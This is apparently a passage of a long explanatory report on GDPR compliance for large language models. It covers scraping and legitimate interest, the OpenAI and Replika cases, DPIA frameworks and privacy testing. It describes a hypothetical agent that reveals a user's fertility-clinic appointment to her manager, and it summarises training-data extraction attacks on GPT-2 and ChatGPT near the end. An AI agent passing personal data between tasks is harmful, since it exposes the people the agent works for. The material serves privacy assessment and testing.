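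Two EDPB documents explain how to test whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest. Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority requested and the EDPB adopted in December 2024, covers AI models in general. Draft Guidelines 03/2026 cover scraping by private organisations. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), a final version was not expected before the end of the year. The developer must pass all three steps of the test. One example is a start-up that wants to train a Danish-language chatbot on discussion forums.

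A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot and improving threat detection, according to the German law firm SKW Schwarz. "Building a chatbot that answers in good Danish" should pass, while "exploring future opportunities in AI" is too vague. According to Revera, even a general-purpose model with no fixed end use can qualify. Most developers will therefore meet this requirement.

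**Necessity.** The developer must need the personal data for that interest and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. The start-up needs a lot of Danish text, but email addresses do not help a model learn Danish grammar, and posts from a support forum for cancer patients are hardly necessary. The draft recommends setting precise collection criteria, excluding sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, and considering synthetic text. After collection, the developer could filter or pseudonymise what remains. The filters that the EDPB mentions work on syntax, so they can detect a phone number but will miss an identifying description such as "my neighbour's daughter, the one the police picked up at Easter".

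A developer can fairly argue for keeping some names, on the grounds that quality depends on scale and that filtering removes useful knowledge, such as who the prime minister is. This does not justify collecting everything, because the developer can distinguish news about politicians from private people's posts.

**Balancing.** The developer's interest can justify the processing only if people's interests and rights do not override it. As SKW Schwarz summarises the draft, the EDPB gives particular weight to people's control over their data, the chilling effect of feeling watched and what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted a question about tomato blight on an open forum in 2009 expected other gardeners to read it, possibly for years. It is much less obvious that they expected a company to train a model on it. Under Opinion 28/2024, publishing a correct privacy notice does not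 by itself create that expectation.

According to Rijo, the EDPB advises developers to avoid sites that block scraping through a robots.txt file, an ai.txt file or a CAPTCHA. This rule is useful but an imperfect guide to what people who write on a site expect, because the site's operator sets the block and they may not know whether one exists.

Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test. The start-up could limit itself to freely accessible pages, pseudonymise the data early and let people object before collection begins. Where telling each person individually would be impossible or disproportionate, it must publish the information instead. According to Reed Smith, the draft calls for the categories of data, the purposes, the legal basis and as complete a list of sources as possible, ideally with searchable domain names and collection dates. Under Opinion 28/2024, measures that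 the GDPR already requires do not count as additional safeguards in the balancing test, a condition that many assessments overlook. Encrypting the dataset therefore does not count, because it is a security duty, but an opt-out that people can use without giving reasons does, because it goes beyond what the law requires.

### Objections to the draft guidelines

Lawyers who advise companies find the draft too demanding. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with acknowledging that a controller may not know everything it has collected, that models cannot easily unlearn, and that some of the required assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. But it criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly.

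This objection is strong where a duty requires knowledge that nobody has, such as which of a billion pages mention somebody's illness. It is weaker as a general argument for leniency, because if a developer cannot remove a person's data after training, the checks before training become more important.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, wants the opposite change. In its comments of 30 October, it urged the EDPB to state more firmly when developers may not train on scraped data, which EPIC believes is nearly always. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers that scrape for general resale. AI developers may then acquire these brokers' datasets without anyone having first defined the scope of the collection, secured a legal basis or assessed the risks.

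The gap is real but smaller than it first appears, because the GDPR still applies to the brokers and the draft covers a developer that reuses a broker's dataset. But such a developer cannot offer people an opt-out before collection, and can only reconstruct what the broker did. EPIC's broader claim of "nearly always unlawful" is hard to reconcile with a test that the EDPB deliberately applies case by case. No final decision by a European authority has settled whether training a large general-purpose model on scraped text passes that test.

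### Special categories in scraped text

A large scrape of the web will contain information about people's health, religion, politics and sex lives. The developer therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Again, the developer cannot realistically get consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It may cover what a politician writes about her own depression, but not a colleague's gossip about it.

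In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Applied literally, this ruling would make almost any web-scale training set unlawful.

In the draft guidelines, the EDPB considers that the reasoning in an earlier judgment on search engines, *GC and Others* (2019), can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally and that remain despite its precautions. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. The developer must take technical and organisational measures to prevent the collection and dissemination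 of such data, and must analyse whether the court's reasoning applies to its own case.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne drew on the same reasoning in May 2025, when it refused in interim proceedings to stop Meta from training on public posts. However, the comparison has a weak point, because a search engine can remove a link within minutes without affecting the rest of its index, and a developer cannot do the same with a model's parameters. Anyone who relies on *GC and Others* should therefore show that excluding sensitive sources and filtering the data worked, for example by checking samples of the final dataset. Article 4a of the AI Act is not a substitute, because it covers only detecting and correcting bias.

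### When the training was unlawful

Most organisations did not train the model they use. According to EDPB Opinion 28/2024, if the developer had no legal basis, whether that breach affects them depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

| Situation | The EDPB's answer |
|---|---|
| The developer itself uses a model that still contains personal data | Decide case by case, considering whether training and use have separate purposes |
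| Another organisation uses such a model | It must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully |
| The developer made the model truly anonymous before its use | The breach does not make later use unlawful; the GDPR still applies to new personal data, such as prompts |

If the developer also relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the original breach counts in the balancing test, for instance because people had even less reason to expect that use. The third situation most clearly frees the later use from the effects of the original breach, but the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous by showing that the likelihood of obtaining training data about anyone from it is insignificant.

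The second situation matters most for the housing association. It should find out where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should look more closely the greater the risk its own use creates. The EDPB does not expect it to audit billions of pages. A supplier's letter that only promises "GDPR compliance" provides neither piece of information. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* warns deployers that skipping this assessment can itself lead to enforcement.

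The Opinion does not settle how strong the signs of unlawful training must be before a customer should stop using a model, and many developers publish too little for an outsider to judge. If training was unlawful, authorities may order the developer to delete part or all of the dataset or, if necessary and proportionate, the model. Customers would also lose a deleted model, so a DPIA should record how the organisation would replace it.

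### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data, correct errors, have data erased in certain cases and object to processing based on legitimate interest. How far an organisation can honour these rights depends on where the data are.

| Right | Logs and documents | Stored training text | Model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Retrieve the file | Search for the name, with a risk of confusing namesakes | No record to retrieve; test questions reveal only some of what the model retains |
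| Correction | Edit the record | Correct or remove the passage before the next training | Train further, or filter the false answer |
| Erasure | Delete the record | Delete the passage before the next training | Filter the answers, or retrain without the data |
| Objection | Stop using the record | Leave the person out of future training | Much the same limits as erasure |

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records how OpenAI said it handles erasure and correction requests at a hearing in April 2024. After a successful erasure request, its service no longer returns the data in conversations, and the company filters them out of training for future models. To correct a false statement about someone, OpenAI trains the model further where possible and otherwise blocks the statement with an output filter.

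These measures reduce the harm that people notice, but they do not remove the data from the existing model, and a filter has no effect when someone runs a copy of the model without it. OpenAI also argued that data should count as "dematerialised" once software has turned them into tokens for training. That cannot be right for the tokens themselves, because the table that converts words into tokens can also convert them back. The argument would be stronger for the model's parameters, because no single parameter stands for a particular person, but testing is needed to find out whether personal data remain in them.

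ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data are in a trained model, since there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. Researchers are working on unlearning methods, but a controller's DPIA should not depend on those methods maturing. Opinion 28/2024 suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object while an objection still has its full effect.

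### The OpenAI and Replika cases

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has tested several of these points in its case against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying customers, and 440 people in Italy may have been affected. Ten days later the Garante temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. It suspended that order in April in return for a list of changes, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million.

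The Garante's main finding on training concerned when OpenAI documented its legal basis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, began its legitimate interest assessment in January 2023 and completed the first drafts of that assessment and its DPIA on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. The company maintained that it had relied on legitimate interest all along, but the Garante found no document proving that it had identified a legal basis beforehand. The most useful lesson for a general DPIA is that a controller can still breach accountability if it documents a sound argument too late.

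The privacy notice of March 2023 was available only in English, was hard to find and did not explain the training of the models to users or non-users. The Garante considered that a phrase about developing and improving services did not make clear that OpenAI was training a generative model. It also objected that the company had no effective age checks, had not notified it of the March fault and had not run the information campaign it had ordered. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training an LLM and referred that question to the Irish authority.

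OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the court of first instance in Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country answers to that country's authority for cross-border processing. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine.

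The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The court disagreed and, following a 2019 EDPB opinion, held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has taken a final decision. It saw no basis for treating completed and continuing infringements differently, and noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

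ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the annulment a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That is true for the fine but not for other organisations' DPIAs, because the court never examined the alleged infringements. The judgment neither approves OpenAI's late paperwork nor confirms the Garante's criticism of it.

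The Garante's other case concerned Replika, a chatbot that plays a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. In April 2025 the Garante fined the US company Luka €5 million, as the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* reports. Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, and its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. Luka also had no age checks, although it said minors could not use the service. The Garante found that even the newer age checks were deficient, and ordered Luka to make its processing comply with the GDPR.

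Here too the Garante postponed the hardest question, reserving the right to open a separate case on the legal bases across the whole life of the underlying AI system. The two decisions are therefore more useful as a guide to preparation than to the limits of legitimate interest. In both, the Garante faulted the company for lacking a legal basis it could prove, an adequate privacy notice and working age checks. An organisation can put all three in place before launch, whatever the eventual answer on scraping.

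### The pending changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus would address some of these uncertainties. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI, subject to conditions. The proposed Article 88c contained this rule and an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would have created an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out.

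The member states at first opposed Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. It also noted, however, that the EDPB and the EDPS had supported the change if it came with safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a comment from supporters of the reform, had recommended adopting both articles.

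The position the Council of the EU announced on 21 October is more favourable to developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments now want to open up personal data for AI training. The privacy organisation noyb condemned the move in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) and wrote that the member states had "passed" a change to the GDPR, although they had only settled their negotiating position. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

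A developer therefore cannot cite the reform as a legal basis in December 2026. Even the Commission's version would only have confirmed that legitimate interest is available for AI, which the EDPB already accepts in principle. The developer would still have had to show necessity and pass the balancing test, so the change would have been smaller than critics and supporters suggest. The exception for sensitive data would matter more, because an explicit rule would replace an uncertain analogy with search engines.

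The Commission also proposed replacing the national DPIA lists with common EU lists and introducing a common template and method. The EDPB would prepare them and the Commission would adopt them. A template would make assessments easier to compare, but assessors would still lack the facts about training data that suppliers withhold.

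## Choosing a framework and the risk categories it covers

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a draft common template in which the controller describes the processing, examines its lawfulness, necessity and proportionality, assesses the risks, and then sets out an action plan and a decision. Controllers may use any DPIA method, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), but the national authorities intend to adopt the template as their only standard or align their own forms with it. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 June 2026.

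The template has rows for threats but does not list any, so the controller still needs a method for finding them. One table covers the effects of the processing as the controller designed it, and another covers accidents, attacks and malfunctions. The first would include the assistant showing every repair contractor the tenant's message about her son's asthma, if it was designed to do so, while the second would include an intruder copying that message. This distinction helps in comparing methods, because those that grew out of information security are good at finding attacks but can easily miss risks that come from the design itself.

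### The available frameworks

Barberá's method follows the usual order of risk management: identify the risks, estimate and evaluate them, choose measures, evaluate the remaining risks and monitor the system in use. She applies it to three examples: a customer chatbot, a system that monitors students' progress and a travel assistant.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has built on this work. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) distinguishes risks in the model, such as memorisation, from risks in the system around it, such as a memory feature that profiles users. The Council's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) set out four steps: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. They interpret Convention 108+, the Council's modernised data protection treaty, and create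 no new duties. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) reported that a revised draft of 26 August was heading for the treaty committee's plenary in November, although the agenda did not commit the committee to adopting it then.

HUDERIA, also from the Council of Europe, is a broader method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor analyses the context, consults the people affected, assesses the impacts and plans how to reduce them. In February 2026 the organisation approved resources for the context analysis (COBRA) to help users map a system's design and deployment (Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026)). OECD's *HUDERIA* (2026) describes the guidance as technology-neutral, so it is unlikely to list risks specific to LLMs.

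Two data protection authorities offer their own methods. The EDPS published guidance on AI risk management in November 2025 for the EU institutions it supervises. The guidance applies ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights. The CNIL's DPIA method, last revised in 2018, consists of a guide, templates, a catalogue of measures and free software.

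The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its generative AI profile (2024) adds twelve risks, including data privacy and "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated but false content. Two international standards deal specifically with assessments. ISO/IEC 29134 covers privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which are older and more general than DPIAs, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessments of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society.

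Threat lists are narrower tools that a team can apply to a data-flow diagram or use in a workshop. LINDDUN, from the Belgian university KU Leuven, is named after its seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation (people cannot deny something they did), detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. The Spanish authority's LIINE4DU (2024) drops non-compliance and adds inaccuracy, exclusion, deception and data breaches. PLOT4ai, Barberá's library of question cards, covers AI threats well beyond privacy.

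| Framework | Whose risk | Steps | Output | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB template | The person's | Describe, check lawfulness and necessity, assess risks, plan, decide | Completed DPIA | Draft; optional, but authorities plan to adopt it or align with it |
| Barberá | The person's | Identify, estimate, evaluate, treat, monitor | Risk register with measures | Expert report, not an EDPB position |
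| Council of Europe LLM guidelines | The person's, with some effects on society | Identify, assess, mitigate, monitor | Input for an impact assessment | Draft; interprets a treaty |
| HUDERIA | People's, plus democracy and the rule of law | Analyse context, consult, assess impacts, plan mitigation | Impact assessment and mitigation plan | Non-binding guidance |
| EDPS guidance | The person's, through breaches of data protection principles | Identify, analyse, evaluate, treat | Risks matched to technical measures | Guidance for EU institutions |
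| CNIL method | The person's | Describe context, check principles, assess risks, validate | DPIA report and action plan | Optional guidance from an authority |
| NIST framework and profile | People's, organisations' and society's | Govern, map, measure, manage | Selected actions, test results and records | Voluntary US guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Individuals', groups' and society's | Set scope, document the system, assess benefits and harms, review | AI impact assessment | Voluntary standard |
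| ISO/IEC 29134 | The person's | Prepare, assess, follow up | PIA report | Voluntary standard |
| LINDDUN | The person's | Draw data flows, find threats, choose measures | Threats for each data flow | Academic method |
| LIINE4DU | The person's | Apply the threat categories to the processing | Threats for a DPIA | Optional guidance from an authority |
| PLOT4ai | People's and society's | Answer the cards during design and development | Threats and suggested measures | Open library |

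No framework in the table binds a private company, and using one does not prove that a DPIA meets Article 35. However, an authority will find a DPIA easier to check if it follows the authority's own form or the EDPB's rather than a NIST profile.

### Harm to people and cost to the organisation

Most of these frameworks start from harm to people, but an organisation's own losses can still affect the risk score. One example is NIST's Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology (PRAM), a set of four worksheets from 2019. According to *PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the assessor first estimates how likely an operation is to cause problems for individuals, then estimates the impact using "organizational impact factors", such as the cost of non-compliance or damage to the organisation's reputation. In the housing association's case, a leak about an elderly tenant who never complains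 could score lower than the same leak about a journalist, although the GDPR gives no reason to treat the two differently.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, separates the risk to people's rights from the organisation's risk of breaking the law and recommends assessing both in parallel, which is sensible because a board needs to know about both. Because harm to rights is hard to measure, Enríquez proposes studying how data protection authorities set their sanctions and using this as a substitute. But fines depend on too many other factors to be a good measure of harm. For example, a court in Rome annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine because the wrong country's authority had imposed it, but the harm to people whose chat titles had been shown to strangers was the same.

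An organisation that wants figures for both harm to people and harm to itself can keep them in separate columns and base the DPIA's conclusion on the figures for people. This is especially important when it transfers entries from a NIST register, which can legitimately include harm to the organisation.

The Council of Europe's draft guidelines also warn against using an assessment to legitimise processing. An assessor may conclude that no measure is sufficient and that the processing should not start. Risk registers tend to make this option easy to miss because they have a column for measures but none for a decision not to proceed.

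### The catalogue of risks

Barberá has the assessor look for six risk factors before turning to individual risks. Four resemble the criteria for requiring a DPIA: a purpose with serious effects on people, sensitive data, large scale and vulnerable people. The other two are poor data quality and weak security. Her catalogue of individual risks has eleven entries, each with the GDPR articles at stake. The table below gives shortened versions of these entries, with examples (mostly hers) and the closest categories in the other frameworks.

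| Risk | Example | Closest categories elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient protection, leading to a breach | An outsider reads prompts through a badly secured interface | CNIL: illegitimate access, unwanted change, disappearance; EDPS: security; LIINE4DU: data breach; NIST: information security |
| Training data wrongly treated as anonymous | User logs without names still identify the users | LINDDUN and LIINE4DU: linking, identifying; NIST: data privacy |
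| Unlawful personal data in training | A shop trains on purchase histories without telling customers | CNIL: legal basis; LINDDUN: non-compliance; Council of Europe: collection without a legal basis |
| Unlawful sensitive or criminal data in training | Scraped medical records go into a health chatbot | Same as for other unlawful training data |
| Harmful or false output about people | A biased or wrong answer counts against an applicant | EDPS: fairness, accuracy; LIINE4DU: inaccuracy; NIST: confabulation, harmful bias; Council of Europe: hallucination, bias |
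| Missing human intervention | A chatbot refuses loans and nobody reviews the refusals | NIST: interaction between people and AI; PLOT4ai: human oversight |
| Denied rights | Nobody can carry out a request for erasure | EDPS and CNIL: people's rights; LINDDUN and LIINE4DU: unawareness |
| Repurposing | A supplier trains on customers' prompts without their agreement | CNIL: purpose; Council of Europe: reuse in another context |
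| Over-retention | A supplier keeps prompts for debugging longer than necessary | CNIL: storage period; LINDDUN: data disclosure |
| Unlawful transfers | Prompts go to a country without adequate protection | CNIL: transfers outside the EU |
| Excess collection | A company fine-tunes on every support ticket when a sample would do | EDPS: data minimisation; CNIL: data minimisation; LINDDUN: data disclosure |

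The last column omits HUDERIA and the two ISO standards because they mainly set out a process, and the assessor must supply the risk categories. The PLOT4ai cards touch on most of the rows, but the deck is so broad that a team has to choose which cards to use.

Barberá's list works best for checking that an assessment is complete. Its entries overlap because some describe events, such as a breach, and others describe the resulting infringement. For example, a developer that wrongly treats a dataset as anonymous will probably also lack a legal basis for training on it, so counting these as two separate risks would overstate the total risk.

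The list also links each risk to particular ways of using an LLM. It links unlawful transfers to hosted, off-the-shelf and agentic systems but not to self-developed models. This looks too narrow, because a company that trains its own model on rented servers outside the EU may also be transferring data.

Anonymity is the hardest entry to judge by intuition. Enríquez gives an example of five people recorded by gender, age and taste in music. With the names deleted, Peter is still identifiable because he is the only 51-year-old. Sara shares her age with three others, but only one other woman likes metal, so someone who knows Sara's gender and taste in music has a 50% chance of picking the right record. Enríquez compares these risks with an illustrative acceptance limit of 40%. A controller should not copy that limit, because the EDPB's test for an anonymous model is far stricter. Free text is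 even harder to assess because it has no columns in which to count matching records, and a single odd detail can identify its author.

### A trait that nobody disclosed

Suppose a tenant asks the housing association's assistant over several weeks about a broken lift, a grab rail for the bath and a parking space near the door. The assistant's long-term memory stores the note "probably disabled". The tenant never said this, and the note may be wrong.

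The note is personal data, and very likely health data as well. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait. Yet an assessor can easily overlook the note. The EDPB's template begins with a list of the personal data the controller processes, and someone who fills it in from what tenants type will leave out what the model concludes. The CNIL's three feared events do not cover the note, because nobody has gained improper access to it, changed it or lost it. Barberá's catalogue has no entry for inference. The assessor could record it under harmful output or excess collection, but only after noticing it some other way.

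LINDDUN and LIINE4DU do better because their "linking" category covers combining pieces of data to learn more about someone. NIST's profile expressly mentions that models may infer sensitive information that users never disclosed. Barberá and Popa-Fabre discuss such inferences in the most detail. A phone's light sensor, for instance, can indicate how someone sleeps or whether they show signs of seasonal depression. Barberá and Popa-Fabre fear that systems will build an adaptable picture of a person's intentions, which they call "predictive data-caging". They also fear that this will be harder to notice than older profiling because users feel understood instead of stereotyped.

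Their evidence supports part of this claim. In one study they cite, combining text, images and purchase records raised the accuracy of a recommendation system by 43% for sports products at the retailer Walmart. This shows that combining such data can improve predictions about shopping, but not that the system inferred customers' mental states or reduced their autonomy. Better predictions are still enough of a concern that the assessor should list in the DPIA what the system can infer and store, as well as what it collects.

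### An agent that carries data between tasks

A woman lets an agent read her calendar to find a free hour for the dentist. The next day she asks it to move a meeting with her manager, and it writes to him that she cannot come "because of her appointment at the fertility clinic". She had given the agent access to both her calendar and her email, so no access control failed.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and describes each flow by its sender, recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A clinic may send an appointment to a patient's calendar, and an agent may read the calendar to find a free hour. If the patient's manager learns of the appointment, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow violates the expectations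 that made the earlier flows acceptable.

This case falls under repurposing in Barberá's catalogue. Her example is a supplier that trains on customers' data without agreement, which is a decision somebody makes once and can write into a contract. An agent can repurpose data during a task without anyone deciding that it should. The Council of Europe report has a more direct name for the problem, "cross-context data leakage". A LINDDUN diagram would show that calendar data can reach the email tool, but not which facts the agent will pass on.

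According to PPC Land, the August draft of the Council of Europe guidelines warns that an agent's intermediate steps may process personal data even if neither the first input nor the final output contains any. An assessor therefore needs to examine what the agent passes from tool to tool, as well as its answers.

Assessors can use the five elements of contextual integrity to quickly check the information flow between every pair of tools an agent can connect. Contextual integrity is not a legal test, so if a flow fails the check, purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR is the natural legal ground for examining it. The check also gives no clear result where people disagree about what is appropriate. For example, some employees tell their manager about medical appointments and others never would.

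### A false statement about a real person

In August 2024, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years discovered that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was describing him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. According to Barberá and Popa-Fabre, the model had learned to associate his name with crimes because it often appeared near descriptions of them.

That explanation is plausible, but Copilot's web search may also have contributed to the mistake. A search for the journalist's name would have returned his court reports, which the model could then have misread. An assessor who looked only at the model could miss this source of error, and choosing a better model would not rule it out.

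The EDPB's template does not make clear whether a false, defamatory statement from a model is an effect of the design or a malfunction. The system is meant to produce probable text, so no component has broken, but no provider intends it to defame people. Listing the risk in the design table is safer, because a controller who treats false statements as rare accidents may look for a fault to repair when the cause is how the model normally works.

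The frameworks differ on this case. LINDDUN has no category for false data, which is one of the gaps LIINE4DU fills. The EDPS guidance covers it under accuracy. The CNIL's 2018 method fits badly because its "unwanted change" requires a correct record that somebody then alters, although the CNIL's later guidance on AI does list false content about real people. NIST's "confabulation" fits by name but focuses mainly on users who believe the answer, and the journalist could be harmed without being a user. Barberá's catalogue covers both parts of his problem, with one entry for false output and another for the right to correction.

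### How assessments turn out in practice

Research offers little help in deciding which framework protects people best. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024), a scoping review that maps the existing research, found 45 studies of PIAs in practice. It also appraised the quality of this research and noted a shortage of empirical evidence on what the assessments achieve. PIAs may still be useful, but claiming that a particular method has proven effects goes beyond the evidence.

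The Council of Europe report adds interviews with developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers. Barberá and Popa-Fabre acknowledge that the sample is less representative than they wanted. Several companies, including large ones, equated data protection with data security. Some identified risks and chose measures without estimating how likely or serious the risks were. Smaller organisations often failed to distinguish the model from the system.

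Li and colleagues watched 12 students and junior software engineers work through NIST's PRAM worksheets. The participants struggled most with describing their own system. They did not know which design decisions mattered for privacy, found the terms vague and overlooked decisions unless something prompted them. Even a method with an excellent list of threats will not help a team that leaves relevant decisions out of its description, such as how long it keeps logs.

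In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) used published assessments from US federal agencies to test whether an LLM could write the assessment instead. They collected 499 documents but kept only the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the description of the system from the analysis of its risks. From these they extracted 451 passages on risks and 831 on measures. Five LLMs then listed up to ten risks and ten measures from each description, and another LLM judged which of them matched the agency's own.

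The main score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's items that match the agency's) with recall R (the share of the agency's items that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means complete agreement. GPT-5.4 mini, prompted to reason step by step, did best, averaging 0.40 for risks and 0.42 for measures. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B did worst on risks, scoring 0.215, only slightly above the 0.187 for copying the analysis from a randomly chosen other document.

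The types of risk the models missed are more informative than the averages. They missed 30.5% of the risks concerning security and unauthorised access, but 91.2% of those concerning barriers to access, correction or redress. A controller who relied on a model's draft would get reasonable help with passwords and encryption, but almost none with the rights that take up much of the GDPR. Many companies already confuse privacy with security, so they may think the draft is complete.

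The benchmark treats the agency's document as the right answer, so a model is marked down for naming a sensible risk that the officials forgot. The documents are also American and follow US rather than EU law. The most important limit is that all five models were small or reduced versions, and the study gives no score for the strongest models of late 2026. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current LLMs are not ready to automate formal assessments, which holds for the models they tested. They also doubt that larger models alone would solve the problem, but their evidence for this is thin, mainly a comparison between two sizes of the same small model. They did not give the models a catalogue such as LINDDUN's, which they suggest as a next step.

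Li and colleagues also used an LLM, in a tool that turns a system's description into multiple-choice questions, for instance about consent or storage periods. In a test with 24 participants, those who used the tool identified 47% more key design decisions than those who used the PRAM worksheets, and needed 73% less time. The tool does not estimate likelihood or impact, and the study did not measure whether anyone's privacy improved. But it helps with the step the novices found hardest, and the people who know the system still supply the facts.

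### Which combination suits which organisation

Most organisations need a form to record the DPIA and a catalogue of risks to check that the assessment is complete. Some also need a threat list to examine their own data flows. The EDPB's template is the obvious form because the authorities plan to adopt it or align with it, and Barberá's list is the most suitable catalogue for LLMs. Any additions depend on the organisation.

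| Organisation | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Small organisation using a hosted assistant | EDPB template and Barberá's list | Questions about inferences, reuse between tasks and false statements |
| Company building an LLM product | EDPB template and Barberá's list | LIINE4DU on the data-flow diagram |
| Company connecting an agent to tools | EDPB template and Barberá's list | LIINE4DU, and a contextual integrity check for each pair of tools |
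| Developer of a model | EDPB template and Barberá's list | The Council of Europe's model-level risks and NIST's generative AI profile |
| Public body using a high-risk system | EDPB template and Barberá's list | HUDERIA for effects on rights other than privacy |
| EU institution | EDPS guidance | Barberá's list for legal basis, repurposing and transfers |
| International group that already works with ISO standards | ISO/IEC 29134 | ISO/IEC 42005, Barberá's list and a table linking the results to the EDPB template |

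LIINE4DU is a better default than LINDDUN for an LLM product because it includes inaccuracy. A team that already knows LINDDUN can keep it and add false statements to its list of threats. Li and colleagues chose PRAM for their novices partly because LINDDUN was more demanding, so a small organisation without a privacy specialist should probably not begin with either threat list. Such an organisation will gain more from describing its system fully and going through Barberá's eleven entries with the people who run the system.

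The housing association can do this in an afternoon with its repairs manager, its data protection officer and someone from the software firm. For each entry, they should write down where in the data flow the risk could arise or give a reason it cannot, such as "the supplier deletes prompts after 30 days and the contract forbids training on them". They should also invite a tenant, because Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires the controller to seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate, and tenants may know best which facts they would not want a repair contractor to read.

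## Testing what a model reveals about people

The people who run a system can work out together where it stores tenants' letters, but only a test can show whether the model will repeat one. Four kinds of test are common:

| Test | What the tester tries to find out | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Does the model retain a training passage closely enough to reproduce it? | Share of sampled passages that it completes correctly |
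| Extraction | Can an outsider get training text out of the model? | Number of genuine passages obtained, with the attempts or cost |
| Membership inference | Was a given record in the training data? | True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate |
| Trait inference | Can the model work out personal facts from someone's writing? | Share of correct guesses, compared with simple guessing |

Trait inference differs from the others because it concerns whoever wrote the text in the prompt, who may not appear in the training data.

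### Memorisation and extraction

A developer can test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. A typical test uses 50 tokens as the prompt and compares the next 50. The simplest score is the share of passages that the model completes exactly, but this misses paraphrases. If a letter in the training data contains "my son has had asthma since he was four" and the model outputs "her son developed asthma at four", it has revealed the same fact, but the score doesn't count it. A privacy test should therefore also check for particular facts, such as a phone number next to the right name.

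One attempt per passage is too few, because the system picks each token partly by chance. If the model produces a passage with probability q in one attempt, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of success, a single attempt almost always fails, but about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Software can easily send that many prompts, so a test report should state how many attempts the testers made.

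Extraction experiments test how much of a model's training data an outsider can recover. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees.

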